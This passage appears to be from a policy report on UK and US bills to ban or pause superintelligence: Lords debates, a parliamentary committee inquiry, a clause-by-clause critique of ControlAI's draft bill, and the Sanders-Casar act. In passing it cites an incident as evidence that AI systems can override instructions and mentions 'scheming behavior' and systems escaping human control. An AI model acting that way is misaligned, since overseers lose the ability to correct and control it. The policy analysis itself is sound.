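- Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, a view he had formed after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on making safety tests compulsory.
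- Baroness Neville-Jones found a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible while Donald Trump was president.
- Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda get there first. He wanted heavy spending on kill switches that Britain could then offer to the world.
- Lord Stevenson hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence at all.

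Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not say whether it would seek a moratorium. She described AISI's research and Britain's work on international bodies, and said she could not speculate about further legislation. Hunt continued to make his case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urging the UK to lead a pause as governments gathered for the AI summit in India.

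On 3 February, Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence to arrive and what it would mean for the country. Leong said some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", which overstated his answer, and asked when regulation would come. Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Hansard shows no mention of ControlAI in these exchanges, although Berger was leading the group's campaign by that summer.

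Superintelligence had come up in the Lords four times in less than four weeks. Ministers had to prepare answers each time, and their position was the same in early February as in early January.

### The human rights committee hears the case for a ban

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, began its inquiry into AI in July 2025. Most of the inquiry concerned present-day problems such as facial recognition and biased decisions. But Lord Alton, then the committee's chair, was also thinking about larger dangers from early on. In a post on his website, he said he had quoted warnings from Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats to put the inquiry in context (Alton, 2025).

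The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence. The fullest discussion of superintelligence came on 17 December 2025, when two American academics appeared together. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that no company had explained how it would control a superintelligent system. A member asked how worried he was on a scale of one to ten, and he answered eleven. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, put himself at four or five. He was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, but told the committee that his doubts should not discourage it from listening to "the 11s".

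At the end the committee asked each witness for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat, ban its development in the UK, and seek international collaboration on a ban. He would let development resume if researchers ever learned to control superintelligence indefinitely. Mollick asked for a fast-moving public body that would stay close to the latest models, and for investment in a few beneficial uses such as tutoring.

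Yampolskiy's list closely matches the three requests that Fairfax made in the Lords three weeks later. Many people who worried about superintelligence shared similar ideas, so a proposal's resemblance to ControlAI's programme does not by itself show that ControlAI supplied it. No one from ControlAI appeared at that day's hearings or at any of the committee's hearings on AI in 2026. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, did appear at those hearings.

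Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, told the witnesses that someone had sent him an unsolicited copy of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" by post, and that he had never heard of its author. He had read only the introduction. He asked whether people should build bunkers, and Yampolskiy replied that they would not help. UK Parliament publishes the transcript.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence on 25 February, and nobody asked him about superintelligence. He praised the 2023 Bletchley Park summit as British leadership but called its discussion of very long-term risks "a very insular, elite conversation". He preferred what he had just seen in India, where attention went to everyday harms. He also saw no reason to change how AISI was set up, according to the transcript (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A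 year earlier the government had said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, one of the changes campaigners wanted, so ministers seemed to have moved away from the campaign on this point.

### What the committee recommended

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations. The committee wanted an AI bill, a single independent regulator with power to keep dangerous systems off the market, and a legal requirement that developers submit powerful models to AISI for testing.

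In a recommendation that went much further, the committee proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful AI systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A public consultation would settle the details. This is the closest an official body in Britain has come to the campaign's central demand. The proposal is broader than that demand in one respect, because it also names artificial general intelligence, which London-based Google DeepMind openly aims to build.

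The committee did little to publicise this recommendation. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gave subliminal manipulation and the misuse of profiling and biometric data as examples of what to ban, but did not mention superintelligence. A minister could accept most of the report, including the proposed new regulator, without adopting this recommendation.

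Sobel is the clearest link between the committee and the campaign. He was a member during the hearings and chair by the time the report came out, and he sponsored both the kill-switch amendment and the bill that ControlAI drafted. But the transcript for 17 December lists him at an earlier panel with lawyers, not at the session with Yampolskiy and Mollick. He was one of twelve members from several parties, and the committee had other reasons to worry. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the report used OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can override instructions. Only the committee's private discussions would show whether Sobel strengthened the recommendation or the committee would have reached it without him.

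The government's response was due in mid-November. Sobel had already accused ministers of a lack of urgency. He said that waiting to see what happened in such a fast-moving sector would mean noticing the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

### The kill-switch amendment

A committee can only recommend, so the campaign also tried to change a bill already going through Parliament. Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had introduced this bill and ministers wanted it to pass, so the amendment avoided most of the obstacles that stop private members' bills.

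Sobel's amendment would have let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. Goldsmith had asked on 8 January whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms "as with nuclear power plants". More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, a small share of the 650 in the House of Commons.

ControlAI saw a second benefit in the definition of superintelligence, which it said could be the first in any law. Later bills can refer to a term once a statute defines it, so the definition could have made a future ban easier to draft even if no minister ever used the power.

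The Cabinet Office rejected emergency shutdown powers because Britain would be acting alone. This objection has some merit. Berger herself told Ahmed that the UK was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", and a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. Shutdown powers could still have stopped a dangerous system from running on British computers. Whether that would matter depends on how quickly the system could move its work abroad and whether officials could identify the right data centres in time.

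Sobel accepted that a kill switch had limits and presented it as a first step towards a ban. In his PoliticsHome article, he encouraged the Lords to take the amendment forward in the autumn. By then the Hugging Face break-in had given him a concrete example. He also noted that American lawmakers were considering similar powers. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that researchers and legislators met in Parliament on 7 September and again called for safeguards in the bill, along with licences for advanced AI.

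### Who has to disclose help with a speech

Listeners may assume that a peer's speech reflects the peer's own independent judgement. If a campaign group supplied the same argument to several speakers, their agreement can look spontaneous. On 29 January, Stevenson declared that his speech came entirely from his own brain and that he had consulted no "other agency, alive or automatic". He may have had this concern in mind, or he may equally have been joking about chatbots.

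British disclosure rules deal mainly with money. The Lords' code of conduct requires members to declare relevant interests when they speak. Clement-Jones declared on 29 January that he was a paid adviser on AI to the law firm DLA Piper. Peers do not normally have to declare an unpaid briefing, so Fairfax and Hunt told the House more than the rules usually require. In the Commons, MPs must register support worth more than £1,500 from a single source, including help in kind, but an hour of advice or a few paragraphs of a speech are hard to value.

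The statutory register of lobbyists, which Parliament created in 2014, covers consultants whom clients pay to lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants. ControlAI's advisers fall outside it both because they work for their own organisation and because they mostly brief ordinary MPs and peers. British law also does not generally require a non-profit that campaigns outside elections to name its donors. The public therefore depends heavily on what the group and the legislators choose to reveal.

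ControlAI publishes the names of its supporters and states in its account of its UK work that it advises on "legislation, amendments, and debates". It argues that legislators need the information. García Martínez reported that very few of the legislators the team met were up to date on AI or its risks. Peers especially depend on outside help because, unlike MPs, they receive no budget for staff.

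Other organisations' material also reached these debates. On 8 January both Baroness Browning and Clement-Jones used material from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, and Stevenson later thanked researchers at Glasgow University. Unlike these other sources, ControlAI had helped the peers who chose the subject, which gave it some say in what the Lords discussed as well as in what speakers said.

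Some political scientists see lobbying chiefly as free labour for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Fairfax, whom ControlAI helped to write a speech, fits that description well. He told the Lords that he had first spoken there about the subject in his twenties and had returned to it two years before the January debate.

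## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI also wrote a complete bill for Sobel to introduce. It published the draft on 7 September 2026, a day before he presented it, and named itself as the author, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping and presents a British ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

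It is unclear whether Parliament has printed its own text of the bill. Parallel Parliament notes that sponsors of newly introduced bills may not have tabled a full text. Parliament's calendar lists this bill as the "Artificial Superintelligence Bill", without the word "Security". ControlAI's wording has also changed slightly. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote a definition with "capability", where a copy hosted by ControlAI has "capabilities". The change is trivial, but it means ControlAI may since have corrected other errors in that copy.

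### What the draft forbids

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses and puts the Home Secretary in charge, which makes superintelligence a matter of security rather than technology policy. Clause 3 defines ASI by its power to defeat the human authorities, which it lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Because ASI does not exist yet, nobody can inspect it, and much of the draft instead deals with three kinds of precursor. The Home Secretary would have to specify at least the examples below in regulations.

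| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must specify | What the draft does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource: a measurable input to building ASI | Computing capacity on chips designed mainly for AI | Monitors suppliers and their customers |
| Skill: an ability that suggests ASI is getting closer | Hacking; manipulating people into harmful acts; acquiring money; developing dangerous technology | Makes developers take precautions against improving it |
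| Accelerant: a research aim that would make ASI much more likely | Automating AI research | Bans it |

Clause 7 creates the main offences, intentional and reckless development. A person commits the intentional offence by doing work designed to develop ASI or make its development easier. A person commits the reckless offence by taking a substantial risk of developing ASI or making its development easier, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have taken that risk. Clause 9 bans deploying or operating a finished system, and clause 14 bans automating AI research. Someone accused of intentional development could not defend themselves by showing that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or was secondary to other research.

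The maximum sentence for an individual would be life imprisonment. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act 2023. The percentage applies once turnover passes £180 million. A company with a turnover of £5 billion could be fined up to £500 million, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about £685,000, for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and normally have them destroyed, which could harm a company whose main asset is a model more than the fine would.

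The same penalties apply to automating AI research, even if the resulting system never comes close to threatening anyone.

Under clause 12, the Home Secretary would publish a register of companies that supply AI computing power, giving priority to the largest. Each registered company would have to record its customers, how much capacity they use and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. Every supplier, registered or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of an offence. Unlike the draft treaties, the bill does not cap computing power, so a British developer could train a model of any size if it complied with the other rules.

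Part 5 would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban. The government would have to convene a ministerial meeting and rehearse its emergency plans every six months, and report to Parliament on the negotiations every year. The bill could not make other countries sign a treaty. If the talks failed, the British ban would stay in force, because it has no end date and does not depend on what other countries do.

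### A company whose AI agents design its next model

Suppose a London company asks AI agents to improve its next model. Over a weekend, the agents propose changes to the training method, write the code and test hundreds of versions on rented chips. On Monday the engineers choose the best version and begin the full training run.

Clause 6 sets two conditions for treating this as automated AI research. The first is that the agents determine or materially influence the designs or methods, which they clearly do here. The second is that no person has specified or approved those designs before each material stage. The weekend's work probably meets this condition too, because the engineers approved the result on Monday, after the agents had gone through several stages on their own.

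Prosecutors could then charge the company under clause 14. They could also use clause 7, which counts automated AI research as a way of facilitating ASI. Either way, they would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to build superintelligence.

The company might try to stay within the law by having an engineer approve every batch of experiments in advance. Clause 6 does not require the engineer to understand the experiments. Clause 5 disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when setting out whether a system has a dangerous skill, but clause 6 has no such wording. An engineer who clicked "approve" 400 times a night might therefore be enough, which would defeat much of the purpose of the ban.

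The draft defines an accelerant as an "objective", so the company's lawyers could also argue that the objective was a better model and that automation was only the means. Prosecutors would answer that anyone who sets up agents to do research has the objective of enabling them to do it. The prosecutors' reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording allows both.

If the new model also turned out to be better at hacking, the company could face a charge of recklessness. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk of developing ASI whenever someone's work leads to a material improvement in a precursor skill. The court would then consider whether the company had taken the precautions in clause 13, such as filtering its training data and not rewarding the model for hacking. If the company had failed to take them, and that failure was connected with the risk, the court would treat the company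 as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The consequences would extend beyond the company itself:

- The data centre would have to record the company as a customer if the Home Secretary had registered it as a supplier, and report any suspicion that it was breaking the law (clause 12).
- The research director and the engineers could be personally guilty. To escape liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might be, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it (clause 22).
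- Inspectors could enter the offices and test the model without letting the company watch or keep the results. This would make it harder for the company to train a later model to pass the same tests (clause 25).
- The Home Secretary could order the work to stop (clause 26). If the model's skills were approaching a dangerous level, an emergency order could do the same for up to six months at a time, even if the company had obeyed every rule (clause 29).

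Under clause 38, work takes place in the UK if a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational steps happens there. Managing the project from London could count, even if the agents ran in a data centre in Texas. A Californian company that did everything in California would commit no offence, so the draft would restrict Google DeepMind's London staff much more than most of their American competitors.

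### Proving a case before the system exists

A court would struggle to use the definition directly. To convict someone of operating an ASI system, prosecutors would have to show that the system could neutralise the police or the army. If it could, they might be unable to prosecute anyone. In practice, the bill would have to rely on the offences that apply earlier.

Intention is hard to prove at that stage. Executives who say they are building superintelligence usually mean a system more capable than people, and they could honestly deny wanting one that overpowers the government. Clause 7 therefore allows prosecutors to prove instead that the work was designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, or that it amounted to automated AI research.

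Without the presumption in clause 8, a jury deciding whether a defendant was reckless would have to choose between experts who disagree about how close ASI is. The draft does not make clear whether the defendant could rebut this presumption, whereas the next subsection, on developers who ignore the required precautions, expressly allows evidence to the contrary. A judge might well allow such evidence in both cases to protect the presumption of innocence, but a law that carries a life sentence should be clear on this point.

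The definition also covers some systems that the drafters may not have had in mind. Clause 5 counts a skill only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction, but Clause 3 has no such condition, so even a hacking program directed by people could qualify as ASI. The offences bind the Crown, so British intelligence agencies could not develop such a program if it would work as well in the UK as abroad. The earlier kill-switch amendment avoided this problem because it covered only systems that could "autonomously" compromise national security, as ControlAI explained.

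Defining ASI by its effects still has an advantage over comparing it with human intelligence, because British security officials have far more experience judging whether something could seriously damage the country than whether a machine exceeds human ability in most domains. The harder problem is linking such damage to the skills that the draft uses as warning signs.

### How far "material improvement" reaches

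Under Clause 13, an improvement in a skill is material if a relevant expert would see it as a "meaningful increase" in what the system can do. This test measures change regardless of the starting level. If one model breaks into 2 out of 100 test computers and its successor breaks into 10, an expert would probably call the fivefold increase meaningful, although the new model still fails nine times out of ten.

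Some of the skills are also defined very broadly. An AI system has the financial skill if it can independently obtain enough money or revenue to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". An agent that ran a small online shop and paid for its own web hosting would seem to have this skill. Dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so it includes all cars.

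Programming ability makes the problem worse because a model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at attacking it. Clause 13 addresses this by requiring developers to identify and manage abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill, even if they are harmless in themselves. A developer might have to choose between making its model worse at programming and risking a breach.

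The draft contains several safeguards against excessive restrictions. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk that its work will materially improve a skill. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threat each precaution addresses and why the precautions go no further than necessary, then review that explanation at least every six months. In a recklessness case, a material improvement would establish only that there was a risk, and prosecutors would still have to show that the developer behaved unreasonably.

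These safeguards help much less against a charge of intentional development. A cybersecurity company might train an AI system to break into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The system would also be able to break in without permission. The company would have set out to improve a precursor skill, which clause 7 counts as facilitating ASI, and its good purpose would not be a defence. On a literal reading, its staff could face life imprisonment.

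Clause 13 also limits its definition of "material" to use "for the purposes of this section". Clauses 7 and 8, which carry the heaviest penalties, don't define the word. A court could apply clause 13's definition to them, but the draft doesn't require it to.

Some supporters of a ban would welcome this breadth. If nobody knows which improvement would produce a system that people cannot control, it makes sense to stop improvements early, and the stated aim in clause 13 is "avoiding material improvements". But the public argument for the bill concerns a future system that could overpower the state. Before voting for the bill, MPs would need to know that the draft could also stop British developers from releasing most general-purpose models that improve on existing ones.

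### References that lead to the wrong clause

Several cross-references in the copy of the bill hosted by ControlAI do not work. Most would be easy to correct in committee, but some would change how the law operates if left uncorrected.

| Clause | Error | Result on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6(5) | Requires Parliament's approval for regulations under "subsection (5)", although the power to make them is in subsection (4) | The Home Secretary could ban further research aims without a vote in Parliament |
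| 18 and 25 | Cite clause 14(1), but clause 14 has no subsections | The ban on automating AI research has no clear penalty |
| 20 | Cites clause 13(7), the Home Secretary's duty to review the explanation given to Parliament, although the offence is in 13(9) | Developers who ignore the precautions face no fine |
| 24 | Gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4 | The immunity does not cover the main offences, which are in Parts 2 and 3 |
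| 34 | Cites clause 36 for a definition that is in clause 35 | Confusion, but little practical effect |

The error in clause 6 arises because the duty to specify automated research is wrongly listed as item (c) in a definition. If the duty had its own number, the later subsections would each move down by one and their references would be correct. Judges can fix obvious drafting errors, but they are more cautious with criminal laws because people need to know in advance what is illegal.

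The offences would begin three months after royal assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create the schemes that protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents. For up to three months, a researcher who accidentally broke the law could be prosecuted, with no protection for reporting it. The ban on automating AI research would have no effect until the Home Secretary specifies in regulations which research it covers, and the draft sets no deadline for this. A government that disliked the ban could therefore delay it until someone challenged the delay in court.

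### Refusal, a letter and a crowded Friday

Sobel's motion followed ministerial statements on Israel-Palestine and online safety on 8 September (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). He told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power station stationed inside our data centres", and that no company, government or individual knew how to control it. He also used the Brexit campaign slogan "take back control", according to Pinsent Masons.

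The government had already decided against the bill. Before Sobel spoke, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

The letter to Burnham followed three days later, so its signatories were asking him to reverse a decision. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Stan also lists John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. They asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement in 2027. ControlAI published the letter. The government did not change its position on the bill.

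Without government time, the bill had to be taken in order with the other private members' bills. UK Parliament listed it twelfth out of 28 for second reading on 13 November, so it had little chance of a debate. The Conservative MP for Christchurch had introduced five of the eleven bills ahead of it. The House also cannot give a second reading to a bill that it has not printed.

MPs almost certainly did not debate Sobel's bill that day. Six days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would have been wrong if MPs had debated the bill the previous Friday. The bill could have passed second reading without debate, but a single objection would have stopped it, and the government opposed it. It has therefore almost certainly not advanced since September,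 when it had a title and a sponsor but no approval in principle.

Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP from Wales, used time set aside for debates on subjects that backbenchers choose. These debates do not make law. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on international regulation. Before introducing his bill, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that it might not produce an international agreement on its own but would force the government to confront the threat.

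### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AISI had written to him that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

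The institute's letter was more cautious than some of the headlines. The institute wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham told the committee that the outlook was not "all doom".

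He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact, and each differs from the bill in an important way.

| Burnham's guardrail | Closest part of the bill | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | The ban on systems that could defeat the authorities; emergency orders | Burnham has not proposed a ban |
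| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Registers of computing customers; lighter treatment for people who report their own breaches | Burnham wants the public to know about risks, while the bill mostly sends information to the Home Secretary |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing risks | Compulsory inspections and tests | Burnham has so far offered companies AISI's help and asked them to cooperate |
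| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | None | The bill does not accept a beneficial purpose as a defence to intentional development |

Burnham and the bill's drafters agree most closely in their concern about automated AI research, which Burnham called a tipping point and which is the only accelerant the bill names. But they propose very different responses. Researchers could face life imprisonment under the bill, while AISI plans to publish details of international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

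The compact is still a proposal, and its force will depend on details that governments have not negotiated. A country could endorse all four guardrails and still leave companies free to pursue superintelligence. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but no law on frontier AI.

### Whether the campaign shaped the compact

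The G20 plan is the best evidence of the campaign's influence. Sobel asked for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency before he introduced the bill, more than 70 parliamentarians repeated the request on 11 September, and Burnham then put AI at the top of the agenda. But the signatories wanted Burnham to use the presidency to pursue an international agreement against superintelligence, and he is pursuing something much weaker. Britain was also due to chair the G20 regardless of the campaign, so any prime minister worried about AI would have seen the opportunity.

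Burnham had other reasons to worry. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about that report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that same month for AI development at a "balanced rate", and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter of his own to Burnham, according to Mondaq.

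In the week before Burnham's statement, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The government credits Burnham's conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the committee session. 10 Downing Street does not mention ControlAI, Sobel's bill or a prohibition. This omission proves little by itself, since governments rarely credit campaigners whose bill they have just rejected.

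None of Burnham's guardrails contains an idea specific to the bill, such as restricting precursor skills or banning automated AI research. Two of them, on incident reports and outside checks, are closer to measures Amodei had asked the UN Security Council for in September. Many other people had also proposed them, so the similarity does not show that Amodei persuaded Burnham. ControlAI and its supporters may have made the subject harder to ignore, but no public evidence shows that they changed what Burnham proposed.

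The government did announce one amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to use for his kill switch. The amendment commits ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. It would not give them the power to shut down a data centre.

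## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, fifteen days after Sobel presented his bill in the Commons, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. Sanders is an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Two earlier Senate bills had included parts of the idea. One defined superintelligence without banning it, and the other would have halted data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law.

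### Testing before rules

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the government to test the most powerful models before deciding how to regulate them. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would have the Energy Department run the tests. The department would have 90 days to set up a programme, and a developer that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

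The programme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the bill-summary site CongressDocket, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior" (roughly, an AI system secretly working against the people in charge of it). Its definition of artificial superintelligence refers to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance.

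A year later, the threshold looked too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan said in December, so they would have been exempt from the tests unless Congress had agreed to change the definition. The minimum fine comes to only $365 million a year, which a leading developer could afford, although the bill would allow larger fines.

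Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. It was still there in June 2026, although it had sponsors from both parties and its proposal was fairly modest.

### A halt to building

Sanders proposed his own halt in March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. His Senate version, S. 4214, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. This bill, too, went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

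This bill is good evidence that the open letters reached a legislator. Its text cites both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, also quotes the 2023 letter's demand that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. The quotation does not show that the letter persuaded Sanders, because politicians often quote letters to support something they already wanted to do.

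His office also quoted the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in February that, on a similar condition, he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down. The moratorium, however, would have applied in the United States whatever other countries did.

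It would also have let existing data centres train new models. At the rate assumed above for the draft treaties, a site with 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10²⁰ operations a second. It could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours, or more than 300 in a year. Some Democrats rejected the proposal for other reasons, calling it "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*.

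Sanders's second bill restricts training directly.

| | S. 2938 | S. 4214 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| What it restricts | Developers that refuse federal tests | Construction of data centres | Superintelligence; large training runs |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | None | 10²⁵ operations, for the pause |
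| What ends the halt | No halt | A new AI safety law | A working department with rules in place; the ban on superintelligence has no end |
| Who would run it | Energy Department | Congress would decide when to lift it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

### The definition changed in twenty days

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, when they had only a summary, and introduced it on 23 September. Between those dates, they changed the definition of superintelligence. Some outlets treated the announcement as the introduction.

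| | Summary of 3 September | Press release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| First half | AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so | AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance across "most domains" |
| Second half | AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

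The earlier wording comes from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording from a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier version would have banned even AI that only equalled people, which most researchers would call artificial general intelligence. It would have covered a system that did so in a broad range of fields, even if people were still better in most others. The later version is narrower on both points.

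A system has to meet only one half of the definition. The second half is much like ControlAI's British definition. The first half also covers systems that outperform people but could not resist the authorities, which the British draft leaves out.

Like the ban in Miotti's treaty, the act's ban has no compute threshold, so officials would have to judge what a system could do rather than rely on the size of its training run.

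### Present models that might already count

The 3 September wording could have covered models already on sale, because a general-purpose chatbot handles a broad range of tasks and would only have needed to match human performance on them.

Under the later wording, a model has to exceed human performance, so whether any present model qualifies depends on which humans it is compared with. The strongest models of late 2026 probably outperform a typical adult at most tasks that people do in writing or on a computer, such as translation, programming and drafting contracts. Whether they outperform a trained professional in most fields is much less clear, especially on projects that take months. No present model would qualify if the comparison were with the best expert in each field.

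The choice of tasks also matters. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill text refers to "most domains or tasks". Medicine could count as one domain or as several hundred tasks, and a model may do better under one count than the other. A list with many short written tasks would favour the model, while a list with long projects and work that depends on personal relationships would favour people.

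If a model qualified as superintelligence, the company would have to withdraw it, because the ban covers deployment as well as development, and the new department would supervise its destruction. Sanders and Casar evidently do not intend this for today's chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). American courts also tend to read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, which would make the broadest reading hard to enforce. A company's lawyers might still hesitate to rely on that, because the penalty is 20 years in prison.

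### When the pause would end

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would apply to "advanced" systems. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of Hawley's and the same as the one the European Union uses to impose additional duties on developers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, exceeds the threshold according to the estimate Gladstone used.

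The compute threshold would become less effective the longer the pause lasted. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run of just under 10²⁵ operations will match one of today's 10²⁶ runs after about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). Developers could then legally train models as strong as some that the pause was meant to prevent, unless Congress or the department lowered the threshold or another part of the law prohibited those models.

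The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Both conditions depend heavily on politicians, because the president would nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and Congress would have to fund the department. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, opponents in the Senate delayed the confirmation of its first director until 2013. Federal agencies also often take a year or more to write a major rule, because they have to publish a draft and answer comments on it. Companies can then challenge the rule in court.

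A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. The AI industry, which usually resists new regulators, would have a strong reason to want this one operating. The phrase "fully staffed" could also prolong the pause if a court took it literally, since few government departments fill every post.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors said the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company promised to stop only if its safeguards fell behind, and each would judge for itself whether that had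 happened. The bill would demand much more, requiring all of them to stop at once and wait for the government's rules.

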